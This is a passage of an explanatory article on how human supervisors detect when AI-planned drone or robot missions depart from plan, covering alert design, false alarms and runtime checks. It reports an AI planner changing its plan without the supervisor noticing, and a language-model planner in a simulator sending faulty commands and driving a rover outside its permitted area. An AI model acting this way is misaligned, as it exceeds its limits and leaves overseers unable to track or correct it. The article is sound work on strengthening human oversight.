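# Helping a human supervisor see when an AI-planned mission departs from its plan: alerts, displays and explanations

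## What the supervisor of an AI planner needs to know

An AI planner is software that chooses and orders actions to reach a goal. Some planners search through possible sequences of actions, some follow a policy learned in training, and some use a language model to draft the sequence. Militaries are interested in them partly because modern operations are complex. DARPA, the US military's research agency, sought automated aids for managing air combat because networks of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, weapons and sensors had multiplied the options a battle manager must weigh.

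An AI planner can propose or run a mission faster than a person can follow it. The supervisor is still responsible for the mission and can approve, change or stop it. The supervisor needs an interface that shows when the mission has departed from its plan or is going badly for some other reason, and that makes the planner's recommendations understandable.

In the invented mission used as an example throughout, four uncrewed aircraft search three areas, following a plan that an AI planner produced and a supervisor approved. Aircraft 2 is due at its second waypoint (a fixed point on its route) at minute 20. The search must end by minute 60.

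### What a planner does and what a plan contains

In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a textbook on AI systems that act, Ghallab, Nau and colleagues (2025) describe planning as choosing and organising actions. They treat acting as a separate function, because a system carrying out a task still has to decide how to do it as the surroundings change. For example, an aircraft may make an unplanned detour around a cloud.

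The simplest formal model of planning, given in *Lecture slides for Acting, Planning, and Learning*, is Σ = (S, A, γ, cost). S is a finite set of states the world can be in, and A is a finite set of actions. γ(s, a) is the predicted state after taking action a in state s, and is undefined if a is not possible in s. The cost function gives the cost of each action, for instance in fuel. A plan that starts in state s₀ and consists of actions a₁, a₂ and so on therefore implies a chain of expected states, with s₁ = γ(s₀, a₁), s₂ = γ(s₁, a₂), up to a state that meets the goal.

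In the example, one action is "aircraft 2 flies from its first waypoint to its second". If the states include the clock, the next state should have aircraft 2 at the second waypoint at minute 20. A plan of this kind therefore contains a forecast at every step, which a supervisor can check against events. A departure is a difference between the forecast and events in time, place, resources, conditions or results. A learned policy, however, may output only the next action. Someone then has to work out the expected states separately, perhaps by simulation, before a supervisor can compare them with events.

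Plans that people write for one another contain more than actions. *Exercising Command and Control*, a chapter of an older US Army field manual, lists coordinating measures, preparation, the allocation of resources and the timing of execution among the contents of an order. Plans also rest on facts and assumptions, and they may include alternatives, such as "branches" for foreseeable changes and "sequels" for what comes after. The Army also warned against over-precise plans and called a plan "a framework from which to adapt as the situation requires". On that view, a departure from the plan is information and may not need correcting.

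### From making the plan to watching it

*Human-AI Teaming* (US National Academies, 2022) describes the human operator's remaining job as supervisory control. The operator sets the goals, monitors whether operations are going as desired, diagnoses difficulties and steps in when something is wrong. The automation handles all lower-level control.

Army staffs who plan deliberately come to understand the situation as they examine their assumptions, find mistakes in coordination and think through what an enemy might do. A supervisor who receives a finished plan from software has done none of this. She may know that aircraft 2 is due at minute 20 without knowing whether that time has ten minutes of slack or none.

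Speed can reduce the supervisor's role further. The National Academies use the term "on-the-loop control" for operations so fast or so numerous that nobody expects a person to catch an error before it happens, though the person can still switch the automation off or change how it behaves. The four-aircraft search is slow enough for ordinary supervision, but it would move towards on-the-loop control if the planner reassigned aircraft every few seconds.

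### Three levels of situation awareness

The supervisor needs what researchers on human performance call situation awareness. Mica Endsley's 1988 definition divides it into three levels: perceiving what is in the environment, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. Endsley and Jones (1997) apply these levels to combat in *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare*, a report for the US Air Force. The levels also readily apply to the search.

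At level 1, perception, the supervisor sees at minute 20 that aircraft 2 has not reached its second waypoint. At level 2, comprehension, she relates this to the goal and understands that the delay leaves part of an area unsearched, because no other aircraft's route covers the ground beyond that waypoint. At level 3, projection, she sees that aircraft 2 will still be searching at minute 60 unless another aircraft takes over some of its ground. A planner can help with projection by supplying a self-assessment, its own estimate of how likely the mission is to succeed.

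A person can reach one level of awareness without reaching the next. Endsley and Jones note that a novice may perceive everything an expert perceives and still fail to understand how it fits together. They also insist that awareness exists only in a person's mind. Sensors pick up part of what is happening, the interface shows part of what the sensors picked up, and the person absorbs part of what the interface shows. A display can therefore show the position of aircraft 2 while the supervisor remains unaware that the aircraft is late.

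A supervisor needs to understand the situation correctly from early on, because people under time pressure rarely compare many options. Endsley and Jones cite a 1993 study of 183 decisions by tactical commanders, in which 95% rested on recognising the kind of situation. Once commanders had classified the situation, they recalled a response from memory. A supervisor who has misread the mission is therefore unlikely to correct the mistake by deliberating afterwards. Endsley and Jones consider poor awareness with high confidence the most dangerous combination. Someone who knows that her picture is incomplete will look for more information or act cautiously.

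The evidence that situation awareness improves performance is good but has limits. The National Academies cite a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies, in several fields, where situation awareness predicted performance. The count alone doesn't show what share of studies found this. In a 1990 air combat study, awareness was significantly related to performance only among pilots with the technical and operational means to use what they knew. A supervisor who can see the delay but has no authority to reroute an aircraft is in a similar position to the pilots who lacked those means.

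### Why people who only watch notice late

People who monitor automation tend to be slower to detect a problem and then slower to understand it, which is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Suppose the first sign that aircraft 2 has missed its waypoint appears at minute 20 of a 60-minute search. If the supervisor notices it at minute 32 and takes four minutes to find out why, she has 24 minutes left to repair the search instead of 40.

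SA Technologies, Endsley's firm, lists several causes in a set of slides on automation. Watching for rare events is tiring, and a long run without trouble makes people complacent. Automation also changes the feedback people get. A pilot flying by hand feels a headwind in the controls, while a supervisor may see only a symbol moving a little slowly across a map. A third cause is the shift from active to passive processing. A supervisor watching a route unfold can overlook facts they would have had to use if they had worked out the route themselves.

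Endsley et al. tested this with a navigation task that they automated using an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. When the expert system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control the operators had in working with the system, and the researchers judged the shift to passive processing to be the most likely cause. They based that judgement on a single task. If they are right, an alarm at minute 20 would deal with only the first of the two delays. The supervisor would look at aircraft 2 promptly but would still have to rebuild her lapsed understanding of the mission.

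The plan itself can make departures from it harder to notice. According to Endsley and Jones, briefings and rehearsals create strong expectations, and crews process information faster when it matches them and make more errors when it does not. A supervisor who has just approved a timetable is primed to see aircraft 2 arriving on time.

According to Endsley's "automation conundrum", the more functions people automate, and the more reliably the automation works, the less likely operators are to know what they need to know when they must take over. A related claim, the "lumberjack effect", is that more automation improves results while it works but worsens them when it fails, because people have come to depend on it. This claim rests on a meta-analysis, and researchers dispute how widely it applies. In a 2019 critique, Jamieson and Skraaning offered data from a process control scenario as evidence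 against applying the effect to complex workplaces. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later addressed that critique. The dispute concerns how losses grow with the amount of automation. It doesn't settle the simpler question of whether a passive supervisor can fall behind events, which the navigation experiment addressed more directly.

*Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) finds that the warnings Lisanne Bainbridge published about automation in 1983 still apply, and that AI adds a further problem because people struggle to understand AI systems and recognize their limits. A pilot can learn an autopilot's modes from a manual, but a planner that continues to learn may behave differently next month, making the supervisor's understanding of it out of date.

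### Four kinds of trouble a supervisor can miss

The most obvious problem is a mission that isn't following its plan. For example, Aircraft 2 might reach its second waypoint late, at minute 27, or never reach it. The Army calls a departure a "variance", meaning a difference between the actual situation and the plan's forecast for that time or event. *Exercising Command and Control* divides variances into threats and opportunities. An aircraft that finishes its area early has also departed from the plan, and the supervisor may want to know because it could help elsewhere.

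A mission can also go badly while following every step of its plan. For example, all four aircraft may pass their waypoints on time but cover much less ground than they should because haze forces them to make extra passes between waypoints. A supervisor can detect this only with a performance norm, which is a stated standard, such as area searched per hour, below which the mission counts as going badly. Army staffs use "criteria of success" for much the same purpose and may base them on timelines, distances, loss rates or consumption rates. If a plan forecasts how much ground each aircraft will have covered at each moment, a shortfall is also a departure from the plan. Many plans give only times and places, so the norm has to come from elsewhere, usually from the supervisor.

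A failed assumption is harder to see. Suppose the aircraft are looking for a missing boat, and a late report places it outside all three search areas. The aircraft are on time and the search rate is excellent, but the mission has become pointless. In other cases, a failed assumption eventually delays the mission. If the planner assumed light wind and the forecast changes at minute 10, the delay may not appear until minute 40, when some remedies are no longer possible. The Army therefore has staffs check the facts and assumptions behind a plan during both planning and execution.

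The fourth problem is that the planner has changed the plan. Suppose aircraft 2 runs late, and at minute 22 the planner gives its remaining waypoints to aircraft 3. The monitoring software now compares events with the new plan, in which nothing is late. Every indicator shows the mission on schedule, and the supervisor still believes that aircraft 2 will search ground it has already left. The change may well have been a good one, but her next instruction to aircraft 2 could do harm because she would base it on the old plan.

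An Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992. SA Technologies suggests that the crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. If so, the aircraft was following a different plan from the one the crew had in mind. With an AI planner, the software may change the plan itself, which gives the supervisor even less reason to look for a mismatch than a crew who made the entry themselves. The National Academies argue that when tasks can move between people and AI systems during a mission, people can no longer assume the division of work is fixed and have to keep track of it actively.

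These problems often occur together. For example, a headwind that the planner did not assume makes aircraft 2 late, and the delay triggers a revision of the plan. Each problem still requires a different comparison to detect it: events with the plan, results with a norm, the world with the plan's assumptions, and the current plan with the one the supervisor approved. A display that compares only events with the plan can miss the other three problems.

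### Alerts, transparency, explanation and reliance

An alert is a message that interrupts the supervisor to report a departure or a threat. Alerting can fail through false alarms, which are alerts sent when there is no real departure, and missed departures, which are real departures that trigger no alert. Even an accurate alert takes the supervisor's attention from something else, so *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (2011) uses the "value of an alert" to decide whether to send one. For example, a delay of thirty seconds at minute 20 is a real departure but probably doesn't justify an alert.

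Transparency means that the display always shows the planner's goals, reasoning, forecasts and uncertainty. An explanation answers a particular question about the planner's choice, such as why it sent aircraft 3 and not aircraft 4. The National Academies distinguish the two mainly by timing. Transparency helps people understand what the system is doing in real time, while explainability provides the reasons for an action or recommendation afterward. The committee believed that in fast operations, people will decide mostly from the display, and explanations will mostly improve their understanding for next time. When there is time to study a recommendation before approving it, both can affect the decision.

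Whether alerts, displays and explanations help depends on what the supervisor does with the planner's advice. Over-reliance is accepting the planner's advice or silence when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring the planner when it is right. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army report, sets out the possible outcomes and calls over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse". It also proposes a three-level model of what the supervisor's display should show.

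| The planner's advice | The supervisor's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts it | Proper use |
| Right | Overrides it | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Accepts it | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Overrides it with a correct change | Proper rejection |
| Wrong | Overrides it with another mistake | Error |

The last row is easy to forget. A supervisor may rightly doubt the planner's route for aircraft 2 and then choose a worse one.

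Over-reliance produces errors of omission, in which the supervisor misses a problem because no alert came, and errors of commission, in which she follows the system despite signs that it is wrong. Under-reliance comes from distrust, which Chen and colleagues trace most often to a high rate of false alarms. Making alerts sensitive enough to catch every late aircraft may therefore lead supervisors to ignore them. Chen and colleagues also did not expect greater transparency to raise trust in every case. If the display shows that the planner handles strong wind badly, a supervisor should trust the planner less on a windy day.

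## Comparing events with the plan and choosing what to flag

Software can report that aircraft 2 is late only if the plan states, in machine-readable form, where the aircraft should be at minute 20. The software also needs a rule for deciding which delays justify interrupting the supervisor. SRI International, a research institute in California, worked on both problems in the early 2000s, when it built an "execution assistant" for small army units under a DARPA contract. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*, by the SRI researchers David Wilkins, Thomas Lee and Pauline Berry, describes in detail how the system works.

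### Writing a plan that software can monitor

Army orders follow a standard outline, but most entries are free text. A squad leader who reads that the squad should reach a hill at 7 a.m. knows roughly what would count as failure. A program needs that instruction split into separate entries that it can compare with reports from the field. For one task in the search, the entries might look like this.

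| Part of the plan | Entry for aircraft 2 | What the software compares with it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Search from the first waypoint to the second | Messages that the task has started or ended |
| Time | Arrive no later than minute 20 | Time of arrival |
| Place | Stay within 150 m of the planned route | Position reports |
| Expected effect | 6 square kilometres searched by minute 20 | Ground the camera has covered |
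| Required condition | Wind below 20 knots | Weather reports |
| Decision point | At minute 30, the supervisor decides whether to extend the search eastward | The clock and the ground covered so far |
| Contingency branch | If aircraft 2 is 8 minutes late, aircraft 3 takes over its remaining ground | Length of the delay |

What counts as a departure depends on how the plan words a time entry. SRI's format has eight types of entry. Six require a task to start or end exactly at, no later than or no earlier than a given time, and the other two have it run as soon as possible or on order. If aircraft 2 reaches its waypoint at minute 17, it has met an entry of "no later than minute 20" but departed from one of "exactly at minute 20", which a planner might use if aircraft 2 had to meet another aircraft there.

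Places are harder to specify when several people or machines share a task. Wilkins and colleagues give the example of a ten-member squad whose location is taken as the average of its members' positions. When the squad follows a road around a long bend, the average can fall where nobody is standing. A stuck member whose GPS unit is still transmitting can also pull the average away from the others. The right measure depends on the task too, since one member in place is enough to observe a valley, but an attack may need everyone. SRI therefore gave each type of task its own method of checking location.

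Software can identify some of the conditions it needs to monitor. SRI's system can search a plan for conditions that a task requires and that no earlier task brings about. For example, a search may require aircraft 2 to be at search height and the wind to be light. An earlier task in the plan can have the aircraft climb to that height, but no task can produce light wind, so a monitor should check the wind from the start.

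A deadline by itself gives no warning before it passes. An older system, Phoenix, handled this with a "plan envelope", the range of performance an action can show along the way and still succeed. For aircraft 2, the envelope at minute 10 might run from 2.5 to 4 square kilometres searched. A lower figure signals possible failure ten minutes before the deadline, and a higher one suggests the aircraft will have time to spare. The lower edge can also serve as a performance norm. Wilkins and colleagues thought envelopes would fit easily into their system but did not add them.

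### Criteria of success in Army practice

Army staffs assess progress against success criteria as well as the timetable. *Operation Assessment* (2026), a manual from ALSSA, the centre that writes shared procedures for the US services, distinguishes two kinds of indicator. A measure of performance shows whether a force has carried out a task to standard. A measure of effectiveness shows whether the tasks are bringing about the intended change, and it requires several observations over time.

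In the search, the share of planned ground covered by minute 30 is a measure of performance. A measure of effectiveness could be the share of the missing boat's likely locations that the aircraft have ruled out. The two normally rise together. If a late report places the boat outside all three areas, coverage stays high, but the share of likely locations ruled out drops close to zero. A monitor that tracks both can detect a failed assumption that doesn't affect the timetable.

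ALSSA requires a definition for each indicator, a plan for collecting it and, if someone has to calculate it, a formula. Different observers should then arrive at the same figure. Without a definition of "ground covered", for example, one program might count every strip the camera passed over in haze, while another might count only the strips where the camera could have shown a boat. An indicator must also change fast enough to matter, so a coverage figure that arrives every half hour is of little use in a 60-minute search. ALSSA advises staffs to collect what answers the most important questions rather than try to know everything.

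A sample assessment plan in the manual includes checking whether the force is "on or off" plan and treats being off plan as a possible decision point. The older *Exercising Command and Control* gives more detail on how commanders respond. They let an operation continue when variances are minor. If something happens that the plan anticipated, they make an "execution decision", such as starting a branch. If a variance is larger than the plan allows for, they make an "adjustment decision", which changes the plan.

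An alert can show the supervisor which of these decisions she faces. A delay of eight minutes matches the branch in aircraft 2's plan, so the alert can offer the handover to aircraft 3. The plan doesn't cover a boat outside the search areas, so the supervisor should learn straight away that she has no prepared response. The Army also expects commanders to weigh the coordination they lose by changing a plan against the harm of following one that no longer fits. A monitor therefore needs a rough threshold above which a departure is worth correcting.

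### Eight categories of alert

Wilkins and colleagues sort alerts into eight categories because each category generally needs its own detection methods and response. The examples below apply the categories to the search.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Plan constraint violated | Aircraft 2 has not reached its second waypoint on time |
| Policy constraint violated | Aircraft 4's battery falls below the reserve it needs to fly home |
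| New opportunity detected | Aircraft 1 finishes early and could help elsewhere |
| Adversarial activity detected | A hostile vehicle appears near aircraft 3's route |
| Violation, opportunity or adversarial activity projected | At minute 12, aircraft 2 is so far behind that it will probably miss minute 20 |
| Contingency plan suggested | Aircraft 2 is eight minutes late, which triggers the handover to aircraft 3 |
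| System problem detected | Position reports from aircraft 3 have stopped |
| Reporting requirement triggered | A camera picks up an object that the supervisor asked to hear about |

Friendly units report their own positions by GPS, which is accurate to within a few metres. Reports about an adversary combine readings from many sensors and are much less certain. The same alert threshold would therefore produce very different numbers of false alarms in the two cases.

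Policy constraints, such as keeping people and machines safe, apply throughout the mission, whatever the task. Reporting requirements cover facts whose importance the software cannot judge. For instance, a supervisor may know that a particular colour of life raft matters, even though the plan doesn't mention it.

None of the eight categories covers a planner that changes the plan by itself. Human commanders wrote and changed the plans that SRI's assistant monitored. When a user switched to a new plan, the assistant deleted its expectations from the old one. A monitor for AI-planned missions needs to keep the version the supervisor approved, so that it can send an alert when the planner's current version differs in ways that matter.

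### How the assistant follows a movement task

SRI's assistant monitored soldiers and vehicles, but its procedure would work much the same way for aircraft 2. Before the mission, one module loads the plan and sets up monitors for the plan's decision points and the places it marks for observation. The movement task lists the unit, start and end times, destination, route and any contingency. When the task is ready to begin, the assistant runs three routines for this type of task to record when it should start, when it should end and where the unit should be at given times.

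Position reports then arrive, often several times a second. A filter discards reports about units that don't matter to this plan and reports that show no change. For each remaining report, the assistant first checks whether friendly units are in danger of firing on one another. It then compares the unit's reported location with its expected location, if the plan gives one, and deletes the report.

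Time checks run separately. The assistant sets a timer for minute 20 plus a tolerance, and records a success if the arrival comes first or a failure if the timer runs out. Without the timer, a monitor that reacted only to incoming reports would not detect that an aircraft had crashed at minute 15 and stopped reporting.

Some events call for a task-specific response. If sensors detect hostile activity at a place the assistant must observe under the plan, the routine for that task can issue an alert, abort the movement, start a contingency plan or prompt the user to choose. The assistant checks whether each alert is worth sending before it reaches the user.

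The assistant could check only what its developers had modelled. They listed 62 types of task, based on Army field manuals, and implemented 37. For each type they covered time and location, because those were the data they had. The assistant did not warn that casualties might cause a task to fail. In the search, it would also have missed the shortfall in coverage caused by haze.

### The value of information and the value of an alert

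Wilkins and colleagues distinguish the value of information from the value of an alert. The value of information is how much a fact would help the user make decisions. The value of an alert is how much it would help to draw the user's attention to that fact now, after allowing for how much the interruption would disrupt their work.

The value of a piece of information and the value of an alert about it usually go together, but they can differ. Suppose aircraft 1 finishes its area early while the supervisor is steering aircraft 2 away from a storm. She can use the information, but the alert can wait. Or suppose she learned at minute 5 that aircraft 3 has a weak radio, and at minute 22 she is about to send it behind a ridge. Telling her about the radio again gives her almost no new information, but an alert would still be valuable because she seems to have forgotten.

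In theory, software could calculate these values from a list of the supervisor's options, the likely outcomes and the worth of each outcome. SRI's developers did not think anyone could write such a list for a real operation, so they used rules of thumb from military experts to sort each alert into one of four priorities. They warned that precise figures from an inaccurate model give a false sense of security. The thresholds are therefore based on expert opinion, and nobody can show by calculation that they are right.

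The assistant also could not observe what the user was thinking about, so it kept a history of alerts and assumed the user was aware of whatever it had recently reported. This is a weak assumption, since people can dismiss an alert without taking it in.

The default settings put these ideas into practice:

- A unit must be 150 m out of position before the assistant treats its position as worth reporting. This prevents alerts about small detours and errors in position reports.
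- A task must be 30 seconds late. This prevents alerts about delays too short to affect anything.
- After an alert, the assistant holds back alerts of the same type about the same object for 90 seconds if the object is hostile and 120 seconds if it is friendly. This prevents a fresh alert with every position report.
- An alert expires after 12 minutes, which means the assistant no longer counts it as a reason to hold back a new one. This prevents silence about a problem that the user may have forgotten.

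With these settings, the first alert about aircraft 2 would appear 30 seconds after minute 20, and no repeat could appear for two minutes. After that, the assistant could repeat the alert, usually at a lower priority, if the delay grew past a further threshold. The first alert would have expired by about minute 32.

The settings suit soldiers on foot and in vehicles. An aircraft flying at 30 metres a second covers 150 m in five seconds, so the search might need a wider position threshold. SRI let users change the settings and let plans change them for particular tasks. A plan might lower the lateness threshold to 10 seconds for a tightly coordinated task.

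Thresholds were not enough to limit two types of alert that could have overwhelmed the user. The first warned of hostile forces near a friendly unit, which could involve many sensor tracks at once. The assistant grouped the tracks near each unit and sent an alert only when the group became significantly stronger or its nearest member came significantly closer. The second warned of friendly units within weapons range of one another, which is normal on a crowded battlefield. The assistant sent this alert only when a unit strayed into the area that the plan assigned to another unit and was within weapons range of that unit. The same approach could work in the search, where two aircraft close together might be routine at a shared boundary but dangerous elsewhere.

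SRI later adapted the assistant for teams of robots, where alerts went to the robots' control software as well as to a person. When a robot lost sight of a target, the control software needed an alert immediately so it could adjust the sensors. The person received an alert only if the robot had not found the target again within a set interval. The developers also had to allow for robots that looked stuck but were only turning or waiting for a GPS signal.

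### Conditions that the supervisor writes

A supervisor may want alerts about situations that a system's developers did not foresee. Al-Hussaini, Gregory and Gupta, in *An Alert-Generation Framework for Human-Supervised, Multi-Agent Teams*, let supervisors write their own alert conditions in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens when. One of their examples is a meeting, or rendezvous, that two robots are likely to miss. If Lᵢ and Lⱼ are the robots' locations, X is the meeting place and p is the supervisor's chosen probability, the condition is:

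P≥p [ □(t₁,t₂) ¬(Lᵢ = X ∧ Lⱼ = X) ]

The symbol □ means "always", so the formula holds when the probability that the robots are never at X together from t₁ to t₂ is at least p. The software estimates this probability by simulating the rest of the mission many times.

Such conditions are easy to get wrong. The published version of this formula uses the symbol for "eventually" where the description requires "always". As written, it is true if the robots are apart at any moment in the period, so it would trigger an alert for nearly every meeting, including successful ones. A supervisor who made the same mistake would get many false alarms even though the software was working correctly.

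Al-Hussaini and colleagues also describe a check that needs no probabilities. If a robot could not reach the meeting place in time even travelling in a straight line at its maximum speed, it will certainly miss the meeting. For example, if aircraft 2 is 12 km from its waypoint at minute 14 and can cover at most 1.8 km a minute, it cannot arrive before minute 20:40. Such an alert is almost never false, provided the maximum speed is right and allows for a tailwind. But it comes later than a forecast would, because it is raised only once success is impossible. The researchers tested their framework only in simulation.

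### What SRI's evaluation found

SRI tested the army assistant on a simulated operation lasting 13.5 hours. A script with a few dozen reports covered the first 12 hours, and a military simulator modelled the last 90 minutes in detail. More than 45,000 events arrived during those 90 minutes, and the filter passed on 13,000 for comparison with the plan. The assistant issued its alerts less than two seconds after receiving a new fact, within the five seconds users had asked for.

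The battalion commander's assistant issued 78 alerts, of which 26 had the top priority, "flash". All but five of the 78 came in the last 90 minutes, an average of one every 74 seconds. A company commander's assistant issued 36 alerts over the same 90 minutes, and a platoon leader's issued seven. SRI and its military experts concluded that the assistants had reported every important situation. They judged fewer than 10% of the alerts too low in value to have been sent, and none of these were flash alerts.

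These results are encouraging but limited. The developers and the experts who had helped design the system judged the alerts themselves. The developers acknowledged that such judgements are subjective and that they had no firm data on how many unwanted alerts a user would tolerate. They had also deliberately set the assistant to send too many alerts rather than too few. The detailed results come from one scenario, and nobody measured whether commanders with the assistant noticed problems sooner or made better decisions.

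Of the battalion's 78 alerts, 33 concerned hostile forces near friendly units and 17 concerned activity on routes that an enemy might use. Only five reported that a unit was late or out of position. The low share of unwanted alerts is therefore mainly evidence about detecting an enemy, and little evidence of how a supervisor would rate a long series of alerts about late aircraft.

The evidence on the robot version is thinner. SRI tried it in simulation and with two physical robots pursuing two others. The developers reported that it caught all the important situations, but they gave no counts. They found alerts about robots that had stopped reporting especially useful, because people took much longer to notice this on their own. Adapting the army system for robots took about one person-week, which suggests that much of the design carries over to new kinds of mission.

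### Why most alerts can be false even when the monitor is accurate

The value of an alert also depends on how likely it is to be true, which in turn depends on how often real departures occur (the base rate). Suppose a monitor makes 1,000 checks, and 20 of them (2%) concern a real departure. The monitor catches 95% of the real departures, or 19, and raises a false alarm on 5% of the 980 normal checks, or 49. The supervisor receives 68 alerts, and only 19 of them, about 28%, are true.

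In general, if p is the share of checks that concern a real departure, d the share of real departures that the monitor catches and f the share of normal checks that raise an alert, then:

share of alerts that are true = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

| Real departures (p) | Departures caught (d) | Normal checks that raise an alert (f) | Alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 5% | 28% |
| 2% | 100% | 5% | 29% |
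| 2% | 95% | 1% | 66% |
| 2% | 80% | 1% | 62% |
| 20% | 95% | 5% | 83% |

Catching every departure would barely raise the share of alerts that are true, because false alarms come from the far larger number of normal checks. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% of those checks raises the share to about 66%. Such a cut usually means raising the alert threshold, which makes the monitor miss more departures. If it caught 80% of them, the share would still be 62%, but the monitor would miss four departures in 20 instead of one. Whether the higher threshold is worthwhile depends on how serious a missed departure is.

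The same monitor's alerts are more likely to be true when a mission is going badly. In the last row, where 20% of checks concern real departures, 83% of alerts are true. A supervisor who has learned during calm missions that most alerts are false may therefore still expect false alerts in a mission where most are true. Experiments on how people respond to false alarms are relevant to the display's design.

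Monitors that check events continuously need very low false-alarm rates. In SRI's simulation, a 5% rate on 13,000 events would have produced about 650 false alarms in 90 minutes, or seven a minute. A monitor can reduce false alarms by sending an alert only when a second check confirms the departure. If errors on successive checks were independent, this would cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.25%. The monitor would still catch about 90% of departures, and 88% of its alerts would be correct. But errors are often not independent, and a faulty GPS unit, for example, will probably give the same wrong position twice. Waiting for the second check also delays the alert.

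People use "false-alarm rate" for both the share of normal checks that raise an alert and the share of alerts that are false. In the first row of the table these are 5% and 72%. Wilkins and colleagues contrast their own result with a study of a children's intensive care unit in which 86% of alarms were false. With a base rate of 2% and a detection rate of 95%, a monitor would reach that share by raising an alert on 12% of normal checks. SRI's figure of under 10% is also a share of alerts, but it counts unwanted alerts, which can include correct reports of trivial delays, so the two results are not directly comparable.

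### Monitoring plans that a language model wrote

A language model can turn an ordinary instruction into a mission plan, but a monitor can use the plan only if it has the right structure. *One For All* (2025), a paper on farm robots, therefore checks the model's output against a fixed schema, a formal description of the entries a plan may contain. The model plans once, before the mission starts, so the plan doesn't change while the monitor is using it.

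A schema can catch a missing time or an unknown task, but not a complete plan that sends aircraft 2 to the wrong area. According to *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control* (2026), developers of an earlier system for robot swarms explicitly distinguished between a plan that the software accepts and one whose meaning is correct.

One way to look for errors of meaning is to have the model express the mission twice. In *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026), the language model writes a structured task plan and, separately, a set of formal timing requirements. An algorithm then checks whether the two agree. If the plan has aircraft 2 arriving at minute 25 and the requirements specify minute 20, one of them must be wrong. A monitor can also check the timing requirements during the mission. Agreement does not prove that the plan is right,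 because a model that misread the supervisor's instruction could make the same mistake in both versions.

Checks also have to be able to stop a faulty step. *Physical Agentic AI* (2026) reports a simulator experiment with eight planted faults, in which a language model planned missions for a drone and a ground rover. Without enforced checks, the system sent out all eight faulty steps, and six of them made a robot move. It sent commands to robots that it had marked as unavailable. In one case, a rover drove towards a destination outside the permitted area until the mission's 300-second time limit. A monitor that compared the rover only with its plan would have found no departure, because the rover was following a bad plan. Detecting the problem required a separate rule about where rovers may go, which SRI would have classed as a policy constraint.

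*Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) applies the same principle to changes made during a mission. It treats the language model's output as a proposal, which a conventional program checks against the robots' abilities and remaining energy, the order of tasks, safety limits and existing commitments before making it part of the mission. This would also help with a planner that changes its plan unnoticed, because every change has to pass through one point, where software can record it and alert the supervisor if it is large enough.

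During the mission, a monitor also needs an accurate picture of events to compare with the plan. *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (2026) describes language-model agents that write their own plans in ordinary language, carry them out on physical robots and check the results. The hardest part was keeping the system's picture of the world up to date despite noisy sensors, old information and outside changes that its model left out. If the software is using a three-minute-old position for aircraft 2, it may compare that position with the plan correctly but still reach the wrong answer.

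Language models may also make it easier for supervisors to specify what they want monitored. *Defining and Monitoring Complex Robot Activities via LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning* (2025) combines a language model with a conventional planner so that people can describe a robot's activity in ordinary language and ask about its progress, which could spare supervisors from writing temporal logic. The researchers measured the accuracy of the monitoring on synthetic farming data but left a user study for later, so the benefit to supervisors is untested.

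Other recent monitors check the mission as a whole. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) covers required checkpoints, restricted regions and the remaining budget, and checks whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. This matters because a vehicle can drive safely and break no rules while using up the time or energy it needs later. Aircraft 2 could likewise be exactly on its route but have too little battery left to finish.

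With several vehicles, the monitor can detect some problems only by combining their reports. Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric*, check rules for each vehicle, for small groups and for the whole mission. In the search, each of the four aircraft might stay within its own limit on radio traffic while their combined traffic exceeds the limit for the mission.

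When some reports are missing, a monitor may lack the evidence to rule out a violation. Kekatos and colleagues have their monitor return "unknown" in that case, because an all-clear would be unjustified. With this approach, if aircraft 3 stopped reporting, the display would change its area's status from "on schedule" to "unknown", and the supervisor could decide whether to wait or send another aircraft.

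## Forecasting whether the mission will still succeed

A fixed rule for lateness gives the supervisor the same alert whether or not the delay endangers the search. Suppose aircraft 2 reaches its second waypoint at minute 22, two minutes late. If it has 33 minutes of searching left, it will finish five minutes before the deadline at minute 60, but if it has 39 minutes left, it will finish one minute after it.

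Self-assessment is meant to forecast the mission's outcome. For the search, the software might forecast "an 80% chance of finishing by minute 60" and revise that figure as the mission went on.

### The norm behind the forecast

A forecast of success depends on what counts as success. In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023) assume that someone has already set a "performance standard", which means the same as a performance norm. In their tests it was a time limit. A simulated robot had between 60 and 300 seconds to reach its charger, depending on the maze. A robot arm had 300 seconds to arrange nine blocks, however many moves the starting layout required. With a fixed limit like the arm's, a low forecast may mean only that the task is long.

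A norm can also be an amount of work. Suppose aircraft 2 must search 16 square kilometres by minute 60, and the plan has it searching 18 square kilometres an hour. It should have covered 6 by minute 20, but haze has held it to 4. The rate it now needs is:

required rate = (target − amount done) / time left = (16 − 4) / 40 minutes = 18 square kilometres an hour

Aircraft 2 can therefore still meet the norm, but only if the haze lifts at once and nothing else slows it down. This calculation needs no simulation, and a supervisor can check it herself.

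The forecast covers only the result named in the norm, so it would not change if someone reported that the missing boat was outside the search areas.

### Simulating the rest of the mission after a surprise

Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, describe a method called event-triggered generalized outcome assessment. It needs a world model, which here means a simulation of the robot and its surroundings that includes chance events. The software takes these steps:

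1. Before the mission, it simulates the plan and stores the range of states that it predicts for each moment.
2. It calculates its confidence in achieving a result better than a chosen threshold, and reports that confidence.
3. During the mission, it compares each observation with the stored prediction for that moment.
4. If the observation is surprising enough, it simulates the rest of the mission from the current state, replaces the stored predictions and reports a new confidence.

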